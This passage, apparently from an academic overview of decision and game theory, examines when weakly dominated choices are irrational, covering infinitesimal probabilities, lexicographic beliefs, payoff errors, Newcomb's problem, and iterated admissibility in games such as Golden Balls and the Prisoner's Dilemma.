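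Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that an endless run of heads must have probability zero, even if infinitesimal probabilities are allowed. Let x be the probability that every toss of the coin lands heads, and y the probability that every toss from the second onwards lands heads. The first toss is fair and independent of the others, so x = y/2. But both events are endless runs of heads that differ only in when they start, and Williamson held that two events with the same structure must have the same probability. Then x = y, so x = x/2, and the only hyperreal that satisfies this is zero.

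A defender of infinitesimals can deny that x = y. "Heads from the second toss onwards" is true whenever "always heads" is true, and also when only the first toss lands tails. If that extra sequence has a positive probability, y must be larger than x. Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, argues along these lines that regularity can survive Williamson's example. In his view, shifting a pattern along the sequence of tosses normally leaves its probability unchanged, but does not in this example.

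Requiring every possible outcome to have positive probability, a condition called regularity, means giving up some attractive symmetries. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* shows that regular probabilities can change when we rotate or shift a set of outcomes without altering its shape. Suppose we mark a point on the rim of a fair spinner, move one radian clockwise, mark another point, and continue forever. No mark ever falls on an earlier one, because a full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational. If we then rotate all the marks one radian clockwise, each moves to where the next one was, leaving the original set without its first point. If that point has any positive probability, even an infinitesimal one, the rotated set is less likely than the original. But on a fair spinner, rotating a set shouldn't change how likely the pointer is to stop in it.

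The spinner is also a problem for weak dominance. A bet that pays $1 if the pointer stops on any mark weakly dominates a bet that pays $1 if it stops on any mark except the first. But a rotation turns one bet into the other. Someone who thinks that rotating a bet on a fair spinner can't make it better or worse must therefore be indifferent between them. She must reject weak dominance here, whether or not she accepts infinitesimal probabilities.

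Hájek has a more general objection, which he describes as an arms race. If the defender of regularity adds infinitesimals to the possible probabilities, the critic can add more possible outcomes, for example by throwing the dart at the hyperreal numbers between 0 and 1. Each point then lies inside intervals of every infinitesimal width. If an interval's probability equals its width, the probability of the point is smaller than every positive infinitesimal, so it is zero again. *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity* (Pruss 2012) gives an argument that doesn't assume the throw is fair and uses only the sizes of infinite sets. If there are more possible outcomes than values a probability can take, some possible outcome must have probability zero.

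The defender could wait to see how many outcomes there are and then choose a large enough number system. Hájek objects that this departs far from standard probability theory, which fixes the range of probabilities in advance. In *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018) develop an alternative theory and defend it against Williamson, Easwaran and Pruss.

Easwaran himself allows zero probabilities but keeps weak dominance. He agrees that an agent should favor an option with a higher expected payoff, but he denies that she must be indifferent when expected payoffs are equal. She can break the tie by noticing that one option might do better and can't do worse. He also suggests counting an event as more likely than any event it properly includes, even if both have probability zero. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative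 Regularity*, presents a counterexample to this and similar ways of ranking events. But to break the tie between A and B, an agent only has to compare the payoffs in the table, not rank all possible events.

None of these examples shows that an agent may give state 2 zero probability in an ordinary decision. Sarah knows that some contestants on *Golden Balls* split, so she has good evidence against putting the chance at exactly zero. But the examples do show that an event's being possible isn't enough to establish that it has positive probability. The standard argument is therefore sound in most everyday cases, because of what people know about those cases, but it doesn't show that weakly dominated choices are always irrational.

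It also assumes more than it needs to, since A has the higher expected payoff whenever the set of states where A pays more has positive probability. Pruss (2021) makes a related suggestion in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*. He argues that endless coin tosses don't come up in scientific practice, and that we can handle the cases that do by choosing an ordinary probability distribution that is regular enough for the purpose.

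### Weak dominance without beliefs

The economist Charles Manski defends weak dominance without any premise about probabilities. In *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (2008), he describes a farmer who wants to make as much profit as possible. She has to plant corn or soy or leave a field empty, without knowing her future costs, harvest or prices. Savage's theory would have her rank all the options she could ever face and check that her choices from different menus would be consistent. Manski doesn't see why she should care about this. She faces one menu, and he thinks advice is useful to her only if it helps her do well in that choice, a requirement he calls "respect for actuality".

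If the farmer knows only which states are possible, Manski thinks the only advice everyone should accept is not to choose a weakly dominated action. Suppose two suppliers sell her the same seed at the same price, and one of them offers a refund if the crop fails. She can see that she should buy from that supplier without having any belief about how likely the crop is to fail. If neither of two actions dominates the other, Manski regards either choice as rational.

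He recommends removing dominated actions before applying any other rule, because many rules can select them. Maximizing expected payoff can do so, and so can maximin, which selects the action with the best worst case. If one action pays 0 in state 1 and 5 in state 2, and another pays 0 and 3, both have a worst case of 0, so maximin allows either, although the second is dominated. An agent who removes the second action first can use either rule without choosing a dominated action.

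This handles Hájek's dart easily, since the million-dollar option dominates whatever the probability of winning is. But Manski assumes that the agent already has a list of possible states, and his advice depends on what is on it. Even if she is certain that the crop won't fail, she should take the refund if failure is still on her list. If she has removed it, the two offers are equivalent. We then have to ask when she may stop treating a state as possible, rather than whether a possible state may have zero probability. Manski's version is easier to accept, because people often leave a state on the list without being able to say how likely it is.

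An agent who sees that one action weakly dominates another knows that it can't do worse and that it will do better in some of the states she lists. This is weaker than Manski's claim that she *knows* it improves on the other. If the crop succeeds, for example, the refund does the farmer no good. She still has an excellent reason to take it when it is free. But if the supplier charges one cent for it, she is a cent worse off whenever the crop succeeds, and neither offer dominates. Manski's principle then permits either choice, even if a failed crop would mean losing the farm. To decide whether to pay the cent, she needs some idea of how likely failure is.

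### Beliefs with more than one level

An agent could avoid the problem in a finite table by never assigning zero probability. Blume and colleagues think this is too restrictive. In Samuelson's game, for example, Ann can't fully expect the equilibrium of A with left if she must give right a positive probability. They wanted a theory in which Ann could be confident that Bob would play left and still have a reason to prefer A.

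Their solution is a lexicographic belief, an ordered list of probability distributions p₁, …, p_K over the states. The agent first compares her strategies' expected payoffs under p₁. She uses p₂ only to choose between strategies that tie under p₁, then p₃ if they tie again, and so on. People alphabetize words in the same way, looking at the second letter only if the first letters are the same.

In *Lexicographic beliefs and assumption*, Dekel, Friedenberg and Siniscalchi (2016) describe p₁ as the agent's primary hypothesis, in which she is almost fully confident. Her secondary hypothesis, p₂, is one she is willing to entertain but considers infinitely less plausible. The two hypotheses can overlap. For instance, her primary hypothesis may be that a coin is fair, and her secondary one that it lands heads more often than tails. Her belief as a whole has full support if each state has positive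 probability at some level.

In the A/B table, let p₁ be certainty of state 1 and p₂ be certainty of state 2. A and B tie under p₁. Under p₂, A has an expected payoff of 1 and B has 0, so the agent strictly prefers A, even though her primary hypothesis, p₁, gives probability zero to state 2, the only state where A does better.

The same holds whenever one strategy weakly dominates another and the agent's lexicographic belief has full support. The dominating strategy does at least as well in every state, so its expected payoff is at least as high at every level. Each state in which it does better has positive probability at some level, and at the first level where any such state does, its expected payoff is higher. Blume and colleagues use this argument to prove that such an agent never picks a weakly dominated strategy.

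Lexicographic beliefs also meet Lewis's worry about learning. If the agent learns that state 1 is false, she drops p₁, which gave that zero probability, and continues with p₂. In general, she discards every level that gave her evidence zero probability and updates the others by the usual formula.

With finitely many states, an equivalent description uses infinitesimals. If state 2 has infinitesimal probability ε and state 1 has probability 1 − ε, A's expected payoff exceeds B's by ε. Replacing ε with 2ε or ε² doesn't change the agent's choices between strategies with ordinary payoffs. This fits Easwaran's complaint that hyperreals draw too many distinctions, since one belief can give state 2 twice the probability that another does without ever leading to a different decision.

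### How an infinitely small doubt differs from a small one

Blume and colleagues had to weaken the Archimedean axiom, a standard axiom of expected utility theory, to allow such beliefs. The axiom implies that if A is better than B, and B is better than getting nothing, then A is still better than B when it carries some small enough risk of getting nothing instead. A lexicographic agent violates this in the A/B table. She prefers A to B, but a one-in-a-trillion risk of getting nothing would lower A's value under p₁ to just below 1, and she would switch to B.

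Blume and colleagues give an example with a die that can land on a face or, with infinitely smaller probability, on an edge. One bet pays v dollars if face 1 comes up, and another pays $1 if the die lands on face 2 or on any edge. The agent takes the first bet if v is even slightly above 1, and the second if v is 1 or less. No value of v makes her indifferent, because the extra chance of winning on an edge is worth something to her, but less than any positive amount of money.

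A lexicographic agent will therefore never pay for protection against the states in her secondary hypothesis. Consider:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 0 |
| G | 0.999999 | 1,000,000 |

If p₁ is certainty of state 1 and p₂ is certainty of state 2, the agent picks F. She won't give up 0.000001 under her primary hypothesis to gain a million under her secondary one, and she still wouldn't if the gain were a trillion. An agent with an ordinary belief would choose G whenever she gave state 2 a probability above about one in a trillion, because the gain of a million is a trillion times the possible loss.

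For any one finite table, a lexicographic agent makes the same choice as an ordinary agent whose doubt is small enough. In this table, that means a probability below about 10⁻¹², and if G paid a billion in state 2, it would mean one below about 10⁻¹⁵. No positive probability is small enough for every table, so it is risky to treat a real doubt as infinitely small just because it is slight. If state 2 actually has a probability of 0.001, F is worth 0.999 and G about 1,001, so an agent who treats state 2 as only a secondary hypothesis chooses F and loses about 1,000 in expected value.

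The two kinds of doubt also respond differently to evidence. Suppose an agent is confident that a coin is fair, but gives a probability of one in a million to its being two-headed. If it lands heads 40 times in a row, her odds that it is two-headed should rise by a factor of 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, to about 1.1 million to one.

If the two-headed coin was only her secondary hypothesis, 40 heads barely change her beliefs. A fair coin can land heads 40 times, so she keeps her primary hypothesis that the coin is fair, and still thinks the next toss is equally likely to be heads or tails. Easwaran makes the same point about infinitesimal probabilities, which ordinary evidence can never raise to an ordinary level. The agent would abandon her primary hypothesis only if the coin did something that a fair coin could never do. A fair coin can produce any finite run of heads, so she could watch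 a two-headed coin for any finite number of tosses without changing her mind.

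## Errors in payoffs and in the structure of the problem

No matter how an agent treats unlikely states, she relies on her table for each strategy's payoff in them. In state 1 of the A/B table, A only ties with B. If A's true payoff there is slightly lower than the table shows, an agent who is nearly certain of state 1 should choose B.

### Margins for error

Strict dominance can survive small errors in payoffs. Suppose A's payoff exceeds B's by at least d in every state, and every payoff in the table is wrong by less than d/2. Even if the agent has overestimated A's payoff and underestimated B's, the two errors together reduce A's lead by less than d, so A still strictly dominates B. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, defecting would still dominate if every payoff were off by 0.49.

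Errors larger than d/2 can be harmless if they affect both strategies equally. A farmer may badly underestimate how much a drought would cost her, but if she underestimates by the same amount for every crop, she still compares the crops correctly. The d/2 margin is for an agent who doesn't know how her errors are related.

Weak dominance has no such margin, because A's lead in a tied state is zero. Suppose A's payoff in state 1 is really 1 − e, where e is a small positive number, and let q be the probability of state 2. A is then worth (1 − q)(1 − e) + q and B is worth 1 − q. A's lead is

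q − e(1 − q),

which is positive only if q is above e/(1 + e). When e is 0.01, this threshold is about 0.0099, and when e is 0.1, it is about 0.091.

The agent now needs a belief about state 2, but a rough one is usually enough. If e is 0.01, she should choose A whether she thinks the probability of state 2 is 2% or 60%. If A is behind by e in state 1 and ahead by g in state 2, it is the better choice when q is above e/(e + g), so the threshold falls as g grows. For example, if a seed supplier charges a cent for the right to a $100 refund if the crop fails, the farmer should pay it if the chance of failure is more than 1 in 10,000. The same formula applies when e is an insurance premium or the trouble of asking someone for approval before acting.

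A's listed payoff at a tie could also be too low. If A really pays 1 + e in state 1, it strictly dominates B. An agent who suspects that her listed payoffs are inaccurate, but has no reason to think they are too high rather than too low, can keep choosing A. Her expected payoffs are the ones she listed, so A's is still higher by q. To justify switching to B, she needs a reason to think that, in state 1, A's listed payoff is too high or B's is too low.

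### What a wrong table can cost

Small payoff errors can make a weakly dominant strategy suboptimal, but they can't make it much worse than the best alternative. Suppose A is weakly dominant in the agent's table and every payoff is within e of the truth. Take any state and any rival strategy:

1. A's true payoff is at most e below its listed payoff.
2. A's listed payoff is at least as high as the rival's listed payoff.
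3. The rival's true payoff is at most e above its listed payoff.

A's true payoff is therefore at most 2e below the rival's in every state. The same bound holds when we average over the states, so A's expected payoff is within 2e of the best strategy's under any belief.

Any other best reply has this bound only if the agent's probabilities are correct.

The bound of 2e is useless if some payoffs are wildly wrong or an important state is missing. To allow for this, let h be the probability that the table is wrong in one of these ways, and let M be the most the agent could then lose by choosing A instead of the best alternative. If the table is right, she loses nothing by choosing A, so her expected loss is at most hM. If the payoffs may also be slightly wrong in the cases she did foresee, the bound becomes 2e + hM.

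Suppose there is a 1% chance that the table is wrong. If M is 50, the expected loss is at most 0.5, which the agent may accept to avoid estimating any other probabilities. If M is 1,000,000, the expected loss could be as high as 10,000. To limit it to 0.5 again, she would have to give the table only a one in two million chance of being wrong, and few people have grounds for that much confidence in their description of a problem.

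The product hM can grow even as h shrinks. *Robust Bayesian Choice* (Stanca, 2023) gives an example, originally from Kadane and Chuang, in which an agent has to guess a number and her loss is the square of the distance between her guess and the truth. Suppose she is certain that the number is 0, and so guesses 0, but there is really a 1% chance that it is 10,000. The best guess would have been the average, 100, and guessing 0 makes her expected loss 10,000 higher. Now suppose the chance is only 0.1%, but the number might be 1,000,000. The best guess is then 1,000, and guessing 0 makes her expected loss 1,000,000 higher, because the possible loss has grown faster than its probability has shrunk.

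Nothing like this can happen if the stakes are suitably limited. In Stanca's example, an investor divides her wealth between a safe asset and a risky one with bounded returns. A small enough change in her probabilities then changes her maximum expected utility by as little as we like. The optimal division of her wealth may still change abruptly, unless only one division was optimal to begin with.

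An agent can't work out M from her table, because M depends on what she left out of it. But she can sometimes limit M without knowing what the omission was, for instance by investing only money she can afford to lose.

### Two kinds of tie

Whether a payoff error can break a tie depends on why the payoffs were equal. Suppose a town has only one bakery, and a rival is deciding whether to open another. The game has this tree:

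- The rival stays out. The bakery gets 10 and the rival gets 0.
- The rival opens a shop. The bakery then chooses between two responses:
  - It shares the market. Each gets 1.
  - It starts a price war. The bakery gets 0 and the rival gets −1.

The bakery's strategies are plans for what to do if the rival opens. If the rival stays out, the bakery gets 10 under either plan. If the rival opens, the bakery gets 1 from sharing and 0 from fighting a price war. So the plan to share weakly dominates the plan to fight.

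When the rival stays out, the bakery carries out neither plan and the game ends at the same point in the tree under both, so this is a same-outcome tie. If having the town to herself is worth 7 or 12 to the owner instead of 10, the payoffs of both plans change equally. When the rival opens, sharing is still better unless she is wrong by at least 0.5 about what one of the other two outcomes is worth. In general, if A ties with another strategy only through same-outcome ties, and A's payoff is higher by at least d in every other state, A still weakly dominates that strategy after any errors smaller than d/2 in what the outcomes are worth. A strictly dominant strategy has the same margin for error.

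Now suppose the bakery has to print flyers in advance if it plans a price war, before it learns whether the rival will open. If the rival stays out, the owner is left with unused flyers if she planned a price war, but not if she planned to share. She happens to value these two different outcomes equally, at 10, so this is an equal-value tie. If she could sell the unused flyers as scrap paper for 0.01, planning a price war would be slightly better when the rival stays out. Sharing would then be the better plan only if the probability that the rival opens is above 0.0099. Without the scrap sale, the game with flyers has the same payoff table as the game without them, so nobody could tell from the table alone which game has the fragile tie.

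In *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*, Dekel and Fudenberg (1990) study small payoff errors in game trees. They vary only the payoffs at the endpoints, keeping fixed who moves when and what each player knows when moving. Two strategies count as equivalent if they lead to the same endpoints with the same probabilities, whatever the opponents do, so changing the endpoint payoffs cannot make one better than the other.

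Dekel and Fudenberg show that an arbitrarily small bonus can make any admissible strategy the only best reply to some belief, apart from equivalent strategies. An admissible strategy is already a best reply to some full-support belief. If we add the bonus at every endpoint the strategy can reach, a player who uses it is certain to collect the bonus, while one who uses a strategy that isn't equivalent sometimes ends up elsewhere and misses it. For example, suppose X pays 4 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, Y pays the reverse, and Z pays 2 in both. Z is a best reply only when the states are equally likely, and even then it ties with X and Y. If all the outcomes are different and Z's are really worth 2.01, Z becomes the only best reply to that belief. Dekel and Fudenberg were mainly interested in players' doubts about one another's payoffs, which cause further problems when players reason about what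 others will do.

The difference between the two kinds of tie is closely related to a condition in Marx and Swinkels's *Order independence for iterated weak dominance* (1997). As Patty explains in *Root Dominance* (2021), whenever a player is indifferent between two of her strategies, given what the others do, everyone else must also be indifferent to which of the two she uses. Same-outcome ties always satisfy this condition, because switching between the two strategies leaves the outcome, and therefore every player's payoff, unchanged.

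*Golden Balls* violates the condition that a player's payoffs tie only when the outcomes are the same. If Steven steals, Sarah wins nothing whatever she chooses, but her choice decides whether he gets $100,000 or nothing. These are different outcomes, even though both could be described as "Sarah wins nothing", which is why slight concern for Steven was enough to break the tie. Samuelson's game also violates the condition, because when Bob plays left, Ann's choice affects only his payoff.

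Marx and Swinkels studied what happens when we delete weakly dominated strategies, look for more in the smaller game, and repeat. The result can depend on the order of deletion. On *Golden Balls*, splitting is weakly dominated for both contestants, and if we delete it for both at once, only mutual stealing is left. But if we first delete it only for Sarah, Steven gets nothing whatever he does, so neither of his choices dominates the other and we can't delete either. The outcome in which he splits and she takes $100,000 then remains too. When Marx and Swinkels's condition holds, the order doesn't affect the payoffs that remain.

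But the condition doesn't guarantee that a tie is safe from payoff errors. The bakery game satisfies it even in the version with flyers, since a rival who stays out gets 0 whether or not the bakery has flyers left over. A violation of the condition proves that two tied outcomes are different, but we have to look at the outcomes themselves to show that they are the same.

### Choices that influence the state

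Even if the bakery owner has every payoff exactly right, sharing may be the worse plan, because a rival who hears that she intends to share the market may be more likely to open a shop.

Let A be the plan to share and B the plan to fight. In state 1 the rival stays out, and in state 2 it opens:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 0 |

Suppose state 2 has probability p if the owner chooses B and p + k if she chooses A. Her expected payoffs are

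A: 10(1 − p − k) + (p + k) = 10 − 9p − 9k

B: 10(1 − p) = 10 − 10p.

A's expected payoff exceeds B's by p − 9k, so A is worse once k exceeds p/9. If p is 0.09, A is worse if choosing it raises the probability of state 2 by more than one percentage point. If the threat of a price war would certainly keep the rival out, p is 0 and any increase makes A worse. In the extreme case, the rival opens if and only if the owner plans to share, so A yields 1 and B yields 10.

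When the states were independent of her choice, the 10 didn't affect the comparison, whatever its size, because she got it under both plans. Now that her choice can influence the rival, the 10 determines how much she loses by attracting one. The more she values having the town to herself, the less influence on the rival it takes to make A the wrong choice.

Strict dominance can fail in the same way, as it did in the Prisoner's Dilemma when Bob could match Ann's choice. The philosopher James Joyce gives the example of a driver who parks in a rough neighborhood, where a man offers to protect her car for a fee. Drivers who refuse tend to come back to a broken windshield. Suppose he asks for $10 and a new windshield costs $400. She saves $10 by refusing whether or not someone breaks the windshield, so refusing strictly dominates paying. But refusing is a bad idea, because the man is much more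 likely to break the windshield if she refuses. Paying is better if it reduces the chance of a broken windshield by more than 10/400, or 2.5 percentage points.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who makes the same mistake. He reasons that studying for an exam is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he shouldn't study. *Decision Theory*, a draft textbook chapter by Michael Titelbaum, assigns numbers to his payoffs. Passing is worth 18 to him if he studied and 20 if he didn't, and failing is worth −5 if he studied and −3 if he didn't. Not studying adds 2 whether he passes or fails, and passing adds 23 whether or not he studies. So he should study if it raises his chance of passing by more than 2/23, or about 9 percentage points.

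A large lead in every state doesn't rule out this problem. Titelbaum also discusses Richard Jeffrey's example of a country deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons, knowing that its rival will do the same. If both have them, war is worth −100 and peace 0; if neither does, war is worth −50 and peace 50. Disarming is better by 50 whether there is war or peace, so only payoff errors of at least 25 could threaten its dominance. But someone who believes in deterrence might put the probability of war at 0.1 if the countries arm and 0.8 if they disarm. Arming is then worth −10 and disarming −30. Since war is 100 worse than peace under either policy, arming is better only if it lowers the probability of war by more than 50 percentage points, and someone who thinks deterrence works less well than that should still prefer to disarm.

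Savage's theory avoids these cases by requiring the states to be independent of the agent's choice. To meet the requirement, we can often choose different states. Instead of "pass" and "fail", the student can list what would happen under each of his choices. If we ignore the chance that studying would make him fail, there are three possibilities:

| | Passes either way | Passes only if he studies | Fails either way |
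|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 18 | 18 | −5 |
| Don't study | 20 | −3 | −3 |

With the states described this way, the student's choice doesn't affect which column he is in. Neither option dominates the other any longer, so he has to estimate how much good studying would do. Studying is better if the middle column has a probability above 2/23, the same threshold as before. In 1981 David Lewis built a general theory on states like these, which he called dependency hypotheses because each one specifies how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does.

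### Newcomb's problem

Lewis's states describe causal influence, but a choice can also be evidence about a state that it doesn't influence. Philosophers disagree about whether this matters, and the standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted she would take both.

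Taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more whether or not the million is there, so it strictly dominates taking one. Causal decision theorists accept this argument because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and nothing she does now can change that.

Evidential decision theorists evaluate each choice using the probabilities the chooser should assign conditional on making it. If she takes only the opaque box, it very probably contains the million, and if she takes both, it is very probably empty. The extra $1,000 is a thousandth of the million, so on this view she should take one box if doing so makes the million more likely by over 0.1 percentage points. A predictor that is right 50.1% of the time, whichever choice people make, is accurate enough to meet this condition.

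The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the problem is set up to reward irrational people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can agree that it would be rational for an agent to become the kind of person who takes one box if she could do so before the prediction, and still think she should take both once the boxes are in front of her.

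The disagreement also arises in more ordinary cases. In one of Titelbaum's examples, someone at a bar is considering a third cocktail. People with addictive personalities are more likely to order one, and are also more likely to become smokers. Ordering the drink would therefore be evidence that she will become a smoker, but turning it down wouldn't change her personality or make her less likely to smoke. Causal theorists say that she should have the drink if she would enjoy it. A simple evidential calculation can favor turning it down if the correlation is strong enough.

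Evidential and causal decision theory both recommend studying for the exam and paying to protect the car, because in those cases the choice influences the result. They can disagree when the choice is evidence about the state but doesn't affect it. Suppose that choosing A is evidence of this kind for state 2 in the table where A yields 10 or 1 and B yields 10 or 0. If the probability of state 2 is p given B and more than p + p/9 given A, an evidential theorist will choose B. A causal theorist will still choose A, as long as she gives state 2 some probability.

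## Small doubts about what other players want and know

Players can use weak dominance to predict each other as well as to choose their own strategies. If Bob expects Ann to avoid weakly dominated strategies, he can ignore those strategies, and some of his own may then become weakly dominated in the smaller game. But this reasoning depends on what he believes about her payoffs and how she thinks, and he could be slightly wrong about either.

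### Deleting strategies in rounds

Suppose Ann can stay at home, in which case she and Bob both get 2 whatever he had planned. If she goes out, each of them has to pick a concert or a film without knowing which the other has picked:

| | Bob: concert | Bob: film |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: home | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Ann: concert | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: film | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Iterated admissibility means deleting every player's weakly dominated strategies, doing the same in the smaller game, and continuing until there is nothing left to delete. Here it takes three rounds:

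1. Ann gets 2 at home and at most 1 from the film, so we delete her film.
2. Bob's two choices now tie if Ann stays at home, and the concert is better for him if she goes to the concert, so we delete his film.
3. Ann now gets 3 from the concert and 2 at home, so we delete home.

The prediction is that both go to the concert. Informally, Ann wouldn't give up a sure 2 for a chance of getting 1, so if she goes out, Bob should look for her at the concert. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens argued in 1986 that any acceptable theory of games should respect iterated admissibility, and economists have applied it to voting, among other things.

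One difficulty is that the order of deletion can matter. On *Golden Balls*, one order left more outcomes than another. In the next game, different orders lead to contradictory predictions:

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: T | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: M | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Ann: B | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

M weakly dominates both T and B. If we delete T first, right weakly dominates left for Bob, because the two tie against M and right is better against B. We then delete left, and Ann gets 2. If we delete B first, left weakly dominates right, so we delete right and Ann gets 1.

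Iterated admissibility deletes T and B together, which avoids choosing an order, but Bob is then indifferent and both outcomes remain. Left is better for him if Ann plays T by mistake, and right is better if she plays B by mistake. His best choice therefore depends on which mistake is more likely, and deleting one row first amounts to assuming that the other is the more likely mistake.

Larry Samuelson pointed out a more basic problem in 1992, and *A Conceptually Well-Founded Characterization of Iterated Admissibility* (Halpern and Pass, 2019) starts from it. Players begin by treating every strategy of their opponents as possible, and later treat some as certain not to occur. In Samuelson's game, A weakly dominates B for Ann, but only because Bob might play right. Once we delete B, right gives Bob 0 and left gives him 1, so we delete right too. But if Ann becomes certain by this argument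 that Bob will play left, she no longer has any reason to avoid B.

With ordinary probabilities, Ann can't be certain that Bob will avoid some strategy and also give that strategy a positive probability. Hillas and Samet (2014), in *Weak Dominance*, insist on certainty. They assume it is common knowledge that nobody plays a weakly dominated strategy, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This leads to a process that Robert Stalnaker described in 1994, which deletes combinations of strategies rather than whole strategies. In Samuelson's game, we first delete only B with right, the combination in which B does worse than A. Right then remains only in combination with A, where it does worse than left, so we delete A with right too. B with left is never deleted, so Ann may still play B.

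### Doubts about other players' payoffs

In the game with the concert, Bob rules out the film because he is certain Ann won't go to it. Dekel and Fudenberg (1990) asked how much of iterated admissibility is left if players have slight doubts about each other's payoffs. In their model, chance first assigns each player a payoff function that only that player learns. A "sane" player has the payoffs in the original game. In their main proof, the alternative is a "crazy" player who is indifferent between all outcomes, so might do anything.

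Suppose Bob thinks there is a 1% chance that Ann is crazy. He expects a sane Ann to stay at home with probability 0.999 and go to the concert with probability 0.001. He expects a crazy Ann to go to the film with probability 0.8 and to choose each of the other options with probability 0.1. Overall, he gives the film a probability of 0.008 and the concert a probability of about 0.002. Going to the film is worth 3 × 0.008 = 0.024 to him, and going to the concert only about 0.002, so he should plan to go to the film.

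This belief gives positive probability to everything Ann might do, except going to the film if she is sane. Iterated admissibility therefore can't delete going to the film for Bob in the game with doubts. A sane Ann who expects him to go to the film should stay at home, so it can't delete staying at home for her either. The same reasoning works even if the chance that Ann is crazy is one in a million, as long as Bob thinks a sane Ann is even less likely to go to the concert.

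Dekel and Fudenberg proved a general result of this kind. It concerns what economists now call the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure, which deletes all weakly dominated strategies once and then repeatedly deletes only strictly dominated ones. A combination of strategies survives the procedure if and only if there are games with smaller and smaller doubts about payoffs in which sane players can use those strategies, or strategies arbitrarily close to them, without violating iterated admissibility. In the game with the concert, the procedure deletes Ann's film and then stops, because Bob's concert and film still tie if she stays at home.

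The first round survives because any strategy that is admissible for a sane player in the game with doubts is also admissible in the original game. Such a strategy is a best reply to some full-support belief in the game with doubts. Ignoring her opponents' types turns this into a full-support belief about their strategies in the original game. Her payoffs are the same in both games, so the strategy is a best reply to that belief in the original game.

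In later rounds, she is only almost certain that her opponents are sane. As the doubts shrink, her belief approaches one in which her opponents use only strategies that survived the previous round. Her strategy is still a best reply to this limiting belief, so no other strategy strictly dominates it in the smaller game. But the limiting belief may give some surviving strategies probability zero, so another strategy may weakly dominate hers.

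The proof also has to show that every strategy the procedure keeps can survive when players have small doubts. With two players, Dekel and Fudenberg let both be sane with probability 1 − 1/n, only Ann with probability 1/(2n), and only Bob with probability 1/(2n). If n is 100, a sane Ann thinks there is a 1 in 199 chance that Bob is crazy. Any strategy of hers that survives the procedure is admissible, so it is a best reply to some belief that gives all of Bob's strategies positive probability. It is also a best reply to some belief limited to his surviving strategies, because no other strategy strictly dominates it against them. It is therefore a best reply to any mixture of the two beliefs. This lets Ann expect a sane Bob to behave almost exactly as in the second belief, and attribute everything else to a crazy Bob. Since a crazy Bob is indifferent, no round of deletion restricts what she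 can expect him to do.

### Doubts about one's own payoffs

The theorem assumes that all players know their own payoffs. In a footnote, Dekel and Fudenberg add that if opponents may know more about a player's payoffs than she does, even the first round of weak deletion is no longer justified, and only repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies is. In Samuelson's game, all four combinations then survive, whereas the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure leaves only A with left.

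This kind of doubt can also break a same-outcome tie. In the earlier example, the bakery owner gets 10 if a rival stays out. If the rival opens, she gets 1 from sharing the market and 0 from a price war. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the rival secretly belongs to a big chain. A chain would always open, and if she fought it, the town would rally behind her and she would get 3. She thinks an ordinary rival would open only by mistake, with probability 0.001.

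Planning a price war adds 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 to her expected payoff and subtracts about 0.001, so it is now the better plan. Her doubt about what a price war is worth is small before the rival moves, but if the rival opens, there is a 91% chance that it belongs to a chain. The two plans still lead to the same outcome if the rival stays out, but the rival's decision to open is now evidence about her own payoffs, which it wouldn't be if she knew them from the start.

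Dekel and Fudenberg thought players usually know their own payoffs, so they concentrated on doubts about opponents. Whether they are right depends on the game. An owner may know exactly what she would earn with no rival in the market, but her income from a price war depends on facts about the rival.

They also considered cases in which players are almost certain that the payoffs are close to the listed ones, but not that they match exactly. Still more strategies then survive, namely the limits of strategies that survive the procedure in games with slightly different payoffs. B in Samuelson's game is one of these, because it ties with A when Bob plays left.

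### Cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose Ann and Bob play a Prisoner's Dilemma a fixed number of times and add up their payoffs. As before, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. If the payoffs are certain, iterated admissibility predicts that they will defect in every round. Whenever play reaches a point where a player's plan is to cooperate in the last round, that plan earns less than the same plan with defection there instead. Once both are sure to defect in the last round, the same argument applies to the round before it, and so on back to the first round.

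With two rounds, small doubts don't change this. A sane Ann loses 1 by cooperating in round 1. She can make up for it only if Bob is crazy and her cooperation makes him cooperate in round 2, which would gain her 3. If the chance that he is crazy is below 1/3, she should defect.

With three rounds, small doubts can make a difference. Suppose Bob plans to defect in rounds 1 and 3, and to cooperate in round 2 only if Ann cooperated in round 1. If Ann always defects, Bob also defects in every round and gets 3, the most any plan can give him in that case. No plan can therefore strictly dominate his, so the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure can't delete it.

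Dekel and Fudenberg show how a small doubt makes this plan reasonable. Suppose there is a probability ε that Ann is a crazy type who cooperates in rounds 1 and 2, and then cooperates in round 3 if and only if Bob cooperated in round 2. Bob is certainly sane. Iterated admissibility now leaves a sane Ann with two plans, and Bob with two as well. Her total payoffs are:

| | Bob always defects | Bob returns cooperation in round 2 |
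|---|---|---|
| Ann always defects | 3 | 3 |
| Ann cooperates only in round 1 | 2 | 5 |

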